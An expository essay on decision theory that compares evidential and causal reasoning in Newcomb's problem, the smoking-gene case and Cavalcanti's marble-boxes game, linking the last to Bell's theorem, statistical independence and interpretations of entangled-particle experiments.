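# Choosing after one's choice has been predicted: updateless and acausal decision procedures and the marble-boxes game

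## Newcomb's problem and two ways of scoring an act

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when she is unsure of their outcomes. The usual advice is to score each act by the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs and choose the act with the highest score. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use, and the disagreement matters most in problems with a predictor, who has already predicted what the agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly. The two older procedures for such problems are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Two newer ones are functional decision theory, which scores the possible outputs of the agent's decision algorithm, and updateless decision theory, which scores whole plans of action as if the agent had not yet observed anything.

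William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem that started the dispute. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and published it in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that he returned to it in 1974 and 1993.

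An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she entered the room, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside, and if it expected her to take both, it left that box empty. She knows all of this, and the predictor will not touch the boxes again.

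| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To close a loophole, an extra rule says that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. Nozick gave this rule in comments that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). An earlier column on the puzzle had drawn many letters, and of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean the other way. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 39% of the 1,071 who answered in the 2020 survey favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

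### The evidential score

EDT scores an act by the expected payoff given the news that the agent performs it. Write A for an act, O₁, O₂ and so on for the possible outcomes, and u for the value of an outcome to the agent. The score is

EU(A) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) × u(A, Oⱼ)

where P(Oⱼ | A) is the probability of the outcome conditional on the act: how likely the agent would think the outcome if she learned that she had performed A. In what follows a dollar counts as one unit of value.

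Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate, in the sense that whichever act the agent performs, the probability that the predictor expected it is 0.9. Then

EU(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

and an agent who follows EDT leaves the thousand dollars on the table. She would do so with a much worse predictor too. Let p be its accuracy. One box scores 1,000,000p. Two boxes score 1,000 for certain plus a million with probability 1 − p. So one box wins when

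1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough, because the stake that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the stake that does not. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this sum and saw no further problem. As Nozick pointed out in reply, the exact figure assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last.

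The calculation also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both. Without that assumption, the agent compares the probability of the million given that she takes one box with its probability given that she takes both. She takes one box whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001.

### The causal score

CDT scores an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed the agent's beliefs about everything the act cannot influence. The version that David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, set out in 1981 does this with *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. The agent usually does not know which one is true, so she spreads her probability over them. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the hypotheses, the score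 is

CEU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A, Kᵢ) × u(A, Oⱼ)

In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses cover the ground. On one of them the million is in the opaque box, so taking that box alone would bring her $1,000,000 and taking both would bring her $1,001,000. On the other the opaque box is empty, and the same acts would bring her nothing and $1,000. Let q be her probability that the million is there. Then

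CEU(one box) = 1,000,000q

CEU(two boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes scores a thousand dollars higher whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy affects the scores only through q. If the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent thinks she is equally likely to choose either act, q is 0.5 and the scores are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, q falls to 0.1 and the scores fall to 100,000 and 101,000. A more accurate predictor can lower the amount a causal reasoner expects to find, but she will still choose both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites Howard Sobel as holding that this remains so even when the prediction is certain to be right.

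Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, rewrites the evidential score in terms of the same hypotheses as the causal score. The two formulas then differ in one factor, which is P(Kᵢ) in CDT and P(Kᵢ | A) in EDT. The evidential reasoner revises her probabilities for the hypotheses with each act she considers, while the causal reasoner uses the same probabilities for every act. In most decisions an act is not evidence about anything it can't influence, so P(Kᵢ | A) equals P(Kᵢ) and the scores agree.

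CDT can also be formulated with conditionals. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed scoring an act by the probability of conditionals such as "if she took only the opaque box, the million would be there". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. It gives the causal verdict only if the conditionals are read in a suitable way. Cavalcanti notes that Terence Horgan reads them so that they "backtrack", meaning that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have expected that, and so the million would have been there. On this reading, the same formula favours taking one box. Lewis's formula contains no such conditionals, because each dependency hypothesis already states what does and does not depend causally on the agent's acts.

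### The dominance argument

One can reach the causal verdict without probabilities. The million is already in the opaque box or it is not. If it is, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so she should take both. Nozick sharpened the point by supposing that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been looking into it for a week. Whatever this onlooker sees, if he wishes the agent well, he will hope that she takes both boxes.

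Dominance arguments can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that he should therefore not study. He overlooks that whether he passes depends partly on whether he studies. A dominance argument is sound only when the states (pass or fail, full or empty) do not depend on the act, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of dependence matters.

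Many of Gardner's correspondents took independence to be probabilistic. They said the million is far more likely to be there if the agent takes one box, so "full" and "empty" are not independent of her act and the dominance argument fails. The states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" are independent of her act, but neither act dominates on them. If the predictor is right, taking one box is better by $999,000, and if it is wrong, taking two is better by $1,001,000. An agent who uses these states has to weight them by their probabilities, which gives the evidential sum.

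Nozick had formulated this position in his 1969 essay and then given it up because of cases in which an act is evidence of something bad that the act cannot change.

### The smoking gene

Nozick's own example concerned a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the two carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but choosing scholarship would indicate that he probably has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball, since who his father is was settled long ago.

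The version most used since then concerns smoking. Imagine that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that the two go together only because a certain gene tends to produce both. Almost everybody who has the gene and lives long enough develops cancer, and hardly anybody else does. The gene is present in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Fred knows this and is deciding whether to smoke. In Cavalcanti's figures, smoking is worth 1 to him and cancer costs him 100, so he gets −99 if he smokes and has cancer, 1 if he smokes and stays healthy, −100 if he abstains and has cancer, and 0 if he abstains and stays healthy. The evidential scores are

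EU(smoke) = 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19

EU(abstain) = 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2

so on these numbers EDT has Fred give up something he enjoys. For the causal score, let g be his probability that he has the gene, and treat the gene as making cancer certain. Smoking scores 1 − 100g and abstaining scores −100g. Smoking wins by 1 whatever g is, which is the pleasure of smoking and nothing else.

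Most people side with CDT here. Fred's abstaining would be a good sign, but it would not remove a gene he already has. Lewis called the evidential way of choosing "managing the news", because the agent acts to get good news about things she cannot control. If that is a mistake in Fred's case, then an act's correlation with a good outcome is not by itself a reason to perform it, and the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem needs to explain what further reason she has.

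A defender of EDT can reply that Fred knows he likes smoking. If the gene works by producing that taste, he has already learned any bad news from the taste. Given that he has it, cancer is equally probable whether he smokes or not, so the evidential score also favours smoking. Cavalcanti grants that EDT has defences that yield this result. The reply is good in the gene case, but it removes the counterexample to EDT by removing the correlation. It is much harder to make in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor there is good at forecasting the final choice, even for people who have inspected their own inclinations and thought the matter over.

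That difference also makes it risky to argue from Fred to the boxes. Nozick himself warned that one cannot settle a hard case merely by producing a similar easy one, since whatever makes the first hard may also make the right answer different. The gene has nothing to do with the quality of Fred's reasoning, whereas a reader whom the dominance argument convinces is a reader whom the predictor probably expected it to convince. Several of Gardner's correspondents thought this refuted the two-boxers. It does not, because a two-boxer can accept every word of it. She expects to find the opaque box empty and still thinks that, with the contents settled, leaving the thousand behind would only make her poorer. (That one-boxers usually go home richer is a separate argument, and causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality.)

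### When leaving is an option

In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs of both acts depend on what the predictor expected. Suppose the agent can also ignore the boxes and go home with $200,000. This is a *risk-free option*, meaning that its payoff does not depend on the prediction. Suppose too that the predictor fills the opaque box nine times in ten for people who go on to take it alone, and one time in ten for everybody else.

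The evidential reasoner still scores the opaque box at 900,000, so she turns down the $200,000. A causal reasoner who is sure that she will not take the opaque box alone puts the probability that it holds a million at 0.1. She scores the two boxes together at 101,000 and takes the $200,000. If she were less sure and put that probability above 0.199, she would score the two boxes above 200,000 and turn down the $200,000. Eric Cavalcanti's marble-boxes game puts an agent in a similar position, with a risk-free thousand dollars as the alternative to betting.

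Describing agents who see something before they act requires two more terms. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the original problem she observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so her policy amounts to a single act. If both boxes were transparent, her policy would have to cover two observations, for instance "take one box if I see the million, and take both if I do not". Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she has before she observes anything in the problem. With transparent boxes, her prior may make the million likely even though she then sees an empty box. An agent who chooses her policy from the prior can act differently from one who starts from what she sees.

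The two reasoners offered the $200,000 can agree on every fact about the boxes and the predictor's record. They disagree about whether an agent considering an act may count on the predictor having expected that act, and about when she should take the safe option instead.

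## The marble-boxes game and its risk-free thousand dollars

Cavalcanti, a physicist, wanted a Newcomb-like problem that someone could actually set up. He presented the idea in a 2008 talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, *Newcomb's problem and Bell's theorem*, where he criticized causal decision theory for "too strong a prejudice about the causal structure of the world". He posted the full paper in November 2009, when it was due to appear in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The laboratory version of his game uses pairs of entangled particles, but he first describes it with marbles, and that version is enough to make evidential and causal reasoners disagree.

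### The rules

Alice walks into a room in Amsterdam and finds a row of sealed black boxes, numbered from 1 to N. Each box has a red button and a green button. When she presses one of them, a marble of that colour drops out, marked either +1 or −1, and after that the box does nothing. Bob, a game-show host, has a second row of N boxes in his studio in Brisbane, each paired with one of Alice's. Alice's friend Charlie is in the studio to make sure that she can trust the game. He presses the buttons on Bob's boxes at the same moment as Alice presses hers, choosing red or green at random.

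For each pair of boxes, Bob multiplies the two numbers that come out. The product is +1 if the marbles agree and −1 if they differ. He then sorts the pairs into four groups by the colours pressed and averages the products in each group. Write rg for the average over the pairs where Alice pressed red and Charlie pressed green, and likewise for the other three, always with Alice's colour first. Bob computes

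F = rr + rg + gr − gg

A combination that never comes up counts as zero. If F is greater than 2.8, Alice wins $1,000,000. If F is 2.8 or less, she gets nothing. She can also decline to play and take $1,000, whatever is in the boxes. She could press 2^N patterns of red and green, so she has 2^N + 1 options, including declining.

A pair of marbles raises F if the two match, except when both players press green, in which case it raises F if they differ. If the four groups are equally large and a share w of all pairs raises F, then F = 8w − 4. Alice needs F above 2.8, so more than 85% of the pairs must raise it.

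Bob tells Alice that the boxes can predict which button she will press. The predictions are imperfect but better than even odds, and nobody can read a prediction from a single marble. He says that a single source made all the boxes with a numbered red marble and a numbered green marble already in each, and chose the numbers based on which buttons would be pressed. Alice objects that she could look inside, work out the prediction and do the opposite. Bob replies that opening a box destroys both marbles, and that pressing one button destroys the marble of the other colour. Alice has also watched the show for a long time, and almost everyone who takes the challenge wins the million, because F is nearly always very close to 2√2 (about 2.83).

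### Why F should average at most 2

What makes 2.83 remarkable is that without any prediction F should not get past 2. Take a single pair of boxes. Let s and t be the numbers on Alice's red and green marbles, and x and y the numbers on Bob's red and green ones. Only two of the four marbles will ever come out, but all four have numbers, and

sx + sy + tx − ty = s(x + y) + t(x − y)

If Bob's two marbles carry the same number, the first bracket is 2 or −2 and the second is 0. If they carry different numbers, the reverse is true. The nonzero bracket is multiplied by +1 or −1, so the sum for each pair is 2 or −2. The average of this sum over all N pairs therefore can't be more than 2.

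Under the formula, a pair whose sum is 2 is right for three of the four colour combinations, and a pair whose sum is −2 is right for only one. No numbering of the marbles is right for all four, so players can expect to be right at most 75% of the time if their presses are independent of the numbers.

Bob sees only one of the four products for each pair. Gill (2012), in *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem*, pictures the situation as a spreadsheet with a row for each pair and a column for each of the four marbles. In every row, one fair coin determines which of Alice's numbers is visible, and another determines which of Bob's is. Each of Bob's four averages therefore comes from a random quarter of the rows, and in a long spreadsheet a random quarter will have nearly the same average as the whole. So the F that Bob computes should also be at most about 2.

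Luck can push it higher, and Gill proves a limit on how often. Whatever numbers the spreadsheet contains, the chance that F exceeds 2 + η is at most

8 × e^(−N(η/16)²)

Alice needs η = 0.8 to win. With 100,000 boxes, the limit is then smaller than 1 in 10^107. The limit is higher with fewer boxes, and it takes about 3,600 to bring it below 1 in 1,000.

The argument needs the presses to be statistically independent of the marbles. Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026), in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*, show where this assumption comes in. The algebra limits the averages over all pairs, but Bob's averages cover only the pairs where a given combination of buttons was pressed. The two are equal if the presses are independent of the numbers on the marbles, and can differ arbitrarily if they are not. For example, the algebra implies that every pair of boxes is wrong for one combination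 of colours. If Alice and Charlie never press the wrong combination for the pair they have, every pair comes out right and F is 4.

Bob adds that it makes no difference whether the numbers were on the marbles all along. Each box could print its number only when somebody presses a button. Alice and Charlie press at the same moment on opposite sides of the globe, so no signal from one box can reach its partner in time. Cavalcanti covers this case by letting the hidden state of a pair fix only the probabilities of +1 and −1. Each number in the algebra then becomes an expected value between −1 and 1, and the sum still cannot exceed 2.

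### The guessing-box model

Cavalcanti does not specify how the maker of the boxes turns a prediction into numbers. The *guessing-box model* is not in his paper, but it fits his description and makes the calculations easy. For each pair of boxes, the maker guesses which colour Alice will press, but makes no guess about Charlie. If he guesses red, he writes +1 on all four marbles. If he guesses green, he writes +1 on three of them and −1 on Bob's green marble. Then he tosses a coin, and if it lands tails, he reverses all four signs.

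Reversing all the signs together leaves every product unchanged, so the products depend only on the guess:

| Maker's guess | red–red | red–green | green–red | green–green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice will press red | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Alice will press green | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| What the formula rewards | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The only wrong combination is green–green if the maker guessed that Alice would press red, and red–green if he guessed green. If she presses the colour he guessed, the pair is right whatever Charlie presses. If she presses the other colour, the pair is right when Charlie presses red and wrong when he presses green.

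Let p be the probability that the guess is right, and suppose that it is the same whichever colour Alice presses. The products in the red–red and green–red groups are always +1. In the red–green group they are +1 when the guess was right and −1 when it was wrong, so rg = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. In the green–green group the signs are the other way round and gg = 1 − 2p. Adding up,

F = 1 + (2p − 1) + 1 − (1 − 2p) = 4p

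If the maker guesses right about 71% of the time, F comes to 2.83, the figure viewers of the show keep seeing. The million requires p to be above 0.7. "Better than even odds" is not enough, because a maker who is right 60% of the time produces an F of only 2.4.

If the guesses are independent of what Alice presses, the model must stay within the bound of 2, and it does. Let g be the share of pairs for which the maker guessed red. Then rg and gg both equal 2g − 1, so they cancel, and F is 2 for every value of g.

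The coin toss hides the maker's guess by making any single marble equally likely to read +1 or −1. Without it, Alice's marbles would all read +1, and Charlie could tell from a green marble what the maker had guessed Alice would press. When Charlie has pressed green, he and Alice can still recover the guess by comparing their marbles, which agree if the guess was red and differ if it was green, but by then she has already pressed. *Measurement-dependence cost for Bell nonlocality* (Hall and Branciard, 2020) also flips all the outcomes together, so that neither player's results carry any information about the other player's choice.

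If the maker guesses only about Alice, no cleverer design can get a higher F from guesses of the same quality. Hall and Branciard work out the largest possible F when the hidden contents of the boxes are correlated with only one player's choices and each player presses the two colours equally often. This maximum is 4 minus 4 times the probability of the less likely press, given the contents. In the guessing-box model, the less likely press is the one the maker did not expect. Its probability is 1 − p, so the maximum is 4p.

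Banik and colleagues found this limit earlier in another form, in *Optimal free-will on one side in reproducing the singlet correlation* (2012). Friedman, Guth and colleagues (2018), in *Relaxed Bell Inequalities with Arbitrary Measurement Dependence for Each Observer*, restate it as F ≤ 2 + M, where M measures how much the likely contents of the boxes differ between the cases where Alice presses red and the cases where she presses green. M is 0 when the contents carry no information about her press and 2 when they reveal it completely. For the guessing boxes M is 4p − 2, so the two limits agree. Friedman and colleagues treat M/2 as the share of her freedom of choice that the player has lost. On that scale, an F of 2.83 corresponds to Alice losing about 41% of her freedom. In this model, that is equivalent to the maker being right 71% of the time, although it sounds like a larger effect.

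In Bob's own story, the source seems to have predicted Charlie's presses as well. If so, the guesses could be less accurate. The best scheme that Hall and Branciard find for contents fixed in advance needs each guess, about either player, to be right only about 62% of the time. The guessing-box model requires predicting only what Alice will do, so that Charlie's presses can be truly random.

### Playing, or taking the thousand

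Suppose there are 100,000 boxes, and Alice believes each guess is right with probability 0.7071, independently of the others. Suppose also that if she plays, she will press red on half of her boxes and green on the other half. Each of the four groups then contains about 25,000 pairs.

An evidential Alice asks how likely she is to win, given that she plays. Two of the four averages are exactly 1. The other two vary a little by chance. Each product in them is +1 or −1 with an average of 0.414 in one group and −0.414 in the other, which gives a variance of about 0.83, and so the standard deviation of F is

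√(2 × 0.83 / 25,000) ≈ 0.008

The expected F of 2.828 is about three and a half standard deviations above the 2.8 she needs, so her chance of winning is a little over 0.999. Playing has an expected value of more than $999,000, against $1,000 for going home, so she plays.

She would accept much worse odds, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning is worth as much to her as the safe $1,000. With 1,000 boxes her chance of winning falls to about 64%, and she still plays. With 100,000 boxes, however, luck matters so little that her chance of winning is under one in a thousand once p drops below about 0.694, and she then takes the $1,000. An evidential reasoner who thinks the boxes are right 60% of the time therefore takes the safe money in the marble game. In Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs, an accuracy of 0.5005 was enough for her to turn down the $1,000.

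The causal Alice in Cavalcanti's story has watched the same shows. She accepts Bob's explanation of why the winners won. But the numbers are on the marbles already, or at least nothing she does in Amsterdam can affect what comes out in Brisbane, so she takes as her dependency hypotheses the possible ways of numbering the marbles. Let Kᵢ be one such hypothesis for a pair of boxes. Her causal expectation for, say, the red–green product is

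Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × s(Kᵢ) × y(Kᵢ)

where s(Kᵢ) and y(Kᵢ) are the numbers that Kᵢ assigns to Alice's red marble and Bob's green one. The other three products have expectations of the same form. What matters is that the weights P(Kᵢ) are the same in all four, whereas an evidential reasoner would let them vary with the button she presses. With common weights the causal Alice can collect the four products for each hypothesis into a single sum, the sum is never more than 2, and so her causal expectation of F is never more than 2 either.

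In the guessing-box model, she reasons as if the guesses had nothing to do with her presses. If she thinks red and green guesses are equally likely, F has an expected value of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.009. The winning threshold is about 89 standard deviations away, so playing is worth nothing to her and she takes the thousand dollars.

Cavalcanti also has her assume that the same probabilities apply to the contents of every pair of boxes, because the pairs are all identical as far as she is concerned. That is reasonable if she has no idea, before she decides, for which boxes she would press red.

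On Cavalcanti's account, she has no reason to be moved by all the winners. She already believes that the boxes contain good predictions, and people facing such boxes will win. Another season of winners would be just what she expects, so it can't persuade her that pressing a button affects the numbers. She can even agree with the evidential Alice that someone who plays will almost certainly win.

Alice's position is harder to defend than the two-boxer's, though, because she has no dominance argument. Whatever guesses the maker put into the boxes, some pattern of presses follows them and wins the million. Refusing is better than playing a wrong pattern but far worse than playing the right one. She refuses because, by her causal probabilities, any pattern she could choose is almost certainly wrong, so her decision, unlike the two-boxer's, depends on the size of a probability.

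### Pressing green only twice

The causal argument inferred that F will not exceed 2.8 from the claim that its expected value is at most 2. Alice's payment depends on whether F exceeds 2.8, and the expected value doesn't settle that unless chance variation is small. Cavalcanti addresses this in a footnote by assuming enough boxes to make large deviations unlikely. But his rules let Alice choose how many boxes go into each group, so she can make some groups tiny no matter how many boxes there are.

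Suppose she presses red on 99,998 boxes and green on the other two. Suppose also that she has the causal reasoner's probabilities in the guessing-box model, so that each guess is equally likely to be red or green whatever she presses. Then rr is 1 and rg is very close to 0. The other two averages depend on what Charlie does at only two boxes.

| Charlie's presses at the two boxes | Chance | Value of F |
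|---|---|---|
| One red, one green | 1/2 | About 3 or about 1, equally likely |
| Both red | 1/4 | About 2 |
| Both green | 1/4 | About 2, 1 or 0 |

In the top row, gr is 1 and gg is the product from a single pair of boxes. If that product is −1, which happens half the time, F is about 3 and Alice wins. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 1 in 4. The causal score of playing this way is about $250,000, and a causal reasoner who sees the trick plays. Her expected F is only about 1.75, lower than if she had pressed the two colours equally often. But she wins the million only if F exceeds 2.8, so a player who expects to fall far short does better with a noisy F than a steady one.

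The trick works even if the guesses aren't evenly split. If Alice presses red almost everywhere, she may suspect that the maker mostly guessed red. If 71% of the guesses are red, her causal chance is about 1 in 7, which is still worth far more than a thousand dollars. Gill's limit on luck doesn't rule out the trick, because it depends on coin tosses choosing the buttons on both sides.

The rule that a missing combination counts as zero allows another way to exceed the bound. If every marble read +1, Alice could press green on a single box and hope that Charlie pressed red on its partner. If he did, the green–green combination would never occur, and F would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 3. The proof that F is at most 2 on average assumes that all four combinations occur.

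One extra rule fixes both faults. If Alice plays, she must press red on exactly half of her boxes and green on the other half, though she can choose which half. Charlie's random presses then split each half roughly in two, so with 100,000 boxes every average covers about 25,000 pairs. The evidential Alice loses nothing, since she already meant to play this way. The causal Alice again has a negligible chance of winning, so she takes the $1,000. From here on, the marble-boxes game includes this rule and has 100,000 boxes. The number of boxes matters because with only a hundred or so, balanced presses would still give the causal Alice something like a one in a thousand chance of winning by luck, and playing would be worth about as much to her as taking the $1,000.

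The rules still do not specify how the maker makes his guesses. Calculating the evidential and causal scores requires only the probabilities, but applying functional decision theory requires knowing whether he ran Alice's decision algorithm or used some other clue.

### A million closed boxes

Cavalcanti expects causal theorists to object that the marble game is not much like Newcomb's problem. He answers that a theory of rational choice should apply to every decision problem. He also offers a variant intermediate between the marble game and Newcomb's problem.

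Alice faces a million closed boxes and an open box with $1,000 in it. She must pick exactly one closed box, and she may take the open box as well. If the predictor expected her to leave the open box alone, it also predicted which closed box she would pick and put $1,000,000 in that one. If it expected her to take the open box, it put the $1,000,000 in a closed box at random.

Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take only the closed box and all of the people who take both. If Alice uses evidential decision theory, she values taking only the closed box at about $900,000. She values taking both at $1,001, which is the open box's $1,000 plus a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000,000, so she takes only the closed box.

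Suppose she picks box 3679 and finds the million there. The money was there because the predictor had foreseen that she would pick that box, and she can't sensibly believe that picking it put the money inside. Before choosing, a causal reasoner knows that one of the closed boxes contains a million dollars, but not which one, and she may not treat her choice of a box as evidence that it holds the money. Her causal probability of finding the money is one in a million for every box, so a closed box is worth $1 to her, and she takes the thousand.

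As Cavalcanti states the variant, Alice would take the open box even if a closed box were worth much more. She can take it on top of whichever closed box she picks, so it adds $1,000 in every case, and the dominance argument from Newcomb's problem applies unchanged. The variant is closer to the marble game if the open box is an alternative, so that Alice either picks a closed box or goes home with the thousand. Each closed box then corresponds to a pattern of presses. One of them would make her rich, the predictor probably foresaw which one she would try, and there is no dominance argument for refusing. She compares a closed box's expected value of $1 with $1,000, and the $1 is correct only if she thinks the million is equally likely to be in any of the boxes.

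## When a causal reasoner plays after all

Cavalcanti's causal Alice takes the $1,000 because she has the same beliefs about every box and so has no reason to expect any particular pattern of presses to win. But most players would have some idea of how they would press the buttons. Someone who must press red on exactly half of 100,000 boxes will probably think of something simple, such as alternating the two colours.

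### A pattern she might play

Let r be the probability Alice gives to playing the alternating list. The calculation that follows is not in Cavalcanti's paper. It uses the guessing-box model, with a maker who guesses each press correctly about 71% of the time. If Alice is going to alternate, his guesses lean towards that list, and alternating wins with a probability of a little over 0.999. If she is going to do something else, his guesses don't lean that way and alternating has almost no chance. She can't influence which of these is true, but she can have a probability for it, and that probability is r. So

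CEU(alternate) ≈ 1,000,000r

and she plays once r exceeds 0.001.

This is still causal reasoning, because Alice uses the same probabilities for the contents of the boxes whichever act she is evaluating. Unlike the two-boxer, she has no dominance argument, so her choice depends on the size of r.

Her expected F is 2 + 0.83r, so it barely changes, to about 2.002, when r = 0.002. Yet alternating is then worth $2,000 to her. F will be about 2.83 with probability 0.002 and about 2 otherwise. Adding boxes does not reduce that probability, because the guesses tend to favor her either in all the boxes or in none.

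If the maker expected a list that differs from the alternating one at fewer than about 1,700 boxes, alternating still gives an F above 2.8 on average, so r should also include her probability for those lists.

Alice could avoid all this by spreading her probability evenly over the balanced lists, of which there are about 10^30,100. Each would then have a negligible r, and she would go home, as Cavalcanti says. But suppose a friend drew up a balanced list at random yesterday and sealed it in an envelope, and Alice can have the friend press the buttons from it. If Alice is going to use the envelope and the maker foresees which buttons will be pressed, he has foreseen the friend's list. Her causal chance of winning with the envelope is then roughly the probability she gives to using it, however many lists there are.

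### Making up her mind

The value of r changes as Alice deliberates, and *deliberational* causal decision theory takes this into account. As an agent leans towards an act, she gets evidence about what she will probably do, and so about anything correlated with it. She then recalculates the scores and may lean differently, repeating this until the scores give her no reason to change. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, takes this approach from Brian Skyrms's 1990 work on the dynamics of deliberation.

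Suppose Alice starts with r at 0.01. Alternating is worth about $10,000, so she leans towards it and r rises, which makes alternating worth more. By the time she decides, it is worth almost $1 million. If she starts at 0.0005, alternating is worth $500, so she leans towards going home with the $1,000. Then r falls towards zero, which makes going home look better still. Both decisions are stable. At r = 0.001, the two acts have equal scores, but the slightest change in her confidence leads her towards one or the other.

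Philosophers developed this machinery mainly for the opposite kind of problem, in which every act looks worse once the agent has chosen it. As Plommer (2015) explains in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, and he lets the agent choose a probability for each act where no single act passes that test. Plommer argues that this proposal miscalculates the expected utility of such mixed decisions in many cases. Plommer tentatively prefers a proposal by James Joyce, which leads to a similar process of deliberation for a different reason.

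In the marble game, the regret test doesn't rule out either decision. If Alice has decided to alternate, she expects to win, and if she has decided to go home, she thinks the boxes don't favor any list she could try. So the claim that a causal reasoner must take the $1,000 is too strong. She takes it if she initially gives herself less than one chance in a thousand of playing any particular list, but it's hard to see why rationality alone would require her to start with such low probabilities.

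The same argument doesn't work for Cavalcanti's version of the million closed boxes, because the causal reasoner can take the open box along with any closed box. However likely she thinks she is to take box 3679 alone, she expects $1,000 more from taking both. If she had to choose between the open box and a closed one, the problem would work like the marble game. With a predictor who correctly predicts 90% of the people who take only a closed box, she would pick box 3679 once her probability of doing so exceeded about 0.0011.

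### The game with entangled particles

Bob's marble boxes are imaginary, but a laboratory can produce the same figures. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Charlie. The two particles are *entangled*, meaning that quantum mechanics describes them by a joint state rather than a separate state for each. Instead of pressing red or green, each player chooses one of two measurements, each with two possible results, +1 and −1. With suitable measurements, quantum mechanics predicts an F of 2√2, or about 2.83. The pair of results is then right for Bob's formula about 85% of the time, whichever of the four combinations of measurements the players choose.

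The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that a theory cannot reproduce such results if it explains them by hidden variables carried by the particles and makes two assumptions. *Statistical independence* says that the hidden variables are independent of which measurements the players choose. *Local causality* says that, given the hidden variables, what happens on one side makes no difference to the result on the other. Together, these assumptions imply that F cannot exceed 2 on average.

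Cavalcanti noticed that the causal score has the same mathematical form as these theories. A causal reasoner gives each dependency hypothesis K the same weight, P(K), whichever act she is considering, which matches statistical independence. She also treats her act as making no difference to anything outside its causal reach, which matches local causality. Cavalcanti argues that if she thinks her choice of measurement has no influence on Charlie's particle or the hidden variables, her causal expectation of F is therefore at most 2, even though she knows that real experiments give 2.83.

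What she expects depends on how she explains the experiments, and physicists have no agreed explanation. Cavalcanti considers four.

| Explanation | Where the match comes from | Causal expectation of F |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | The results match without any causal link | At most 2, on Cavalcanti's view |
| Nonlocal causation | Events on one side influence distant results | About 2.83 |
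| Superdeterminism | The hidden variables were correlated in advance with the choices of measurement | At most 2 |
| Retrocausality | A choice of measurement influences the particles' earlier state | About 2.83 |

In Bohmian mechanics, particles have definite positions and influence one another at a distance, which is a form of nonlocal causation. A causal reasoner who accepts this theory thinks her choice helps to produce the match, so she plays. She also plays if she believes in retrocausality, because she then thinks her choice influences what the particles were like when they left the source.

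Superdeterminism makes the particles work like the marble boxes. Few physicists believe it, because the hidden variables would have to be correlated with whatever the players use to choose their measurements, even the brightness of the cosmic background radiation. Cavalcanti agrees that this looks like a conspiracy, but he says it is the only one of the four, as far as he knows, that fully fits relativity while causes run only forwards in time.

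### Any doubt at all

An Alice who strongly believes in Bohmian mechanics might seem safe. Cavalcanti replies that she should give at least some probability to the explanations that limit F to 2. Call that probability ε. Her causal expectation of F is then at most

2ε + 2√2(1 − ε)

which is below 2√2 for any ε above zero. He says that Bob need only move the winning mark into the gap between this figure and 2√2. The evidential Alice will still play, and the causal Alice will decline a bet that players nearly always win.

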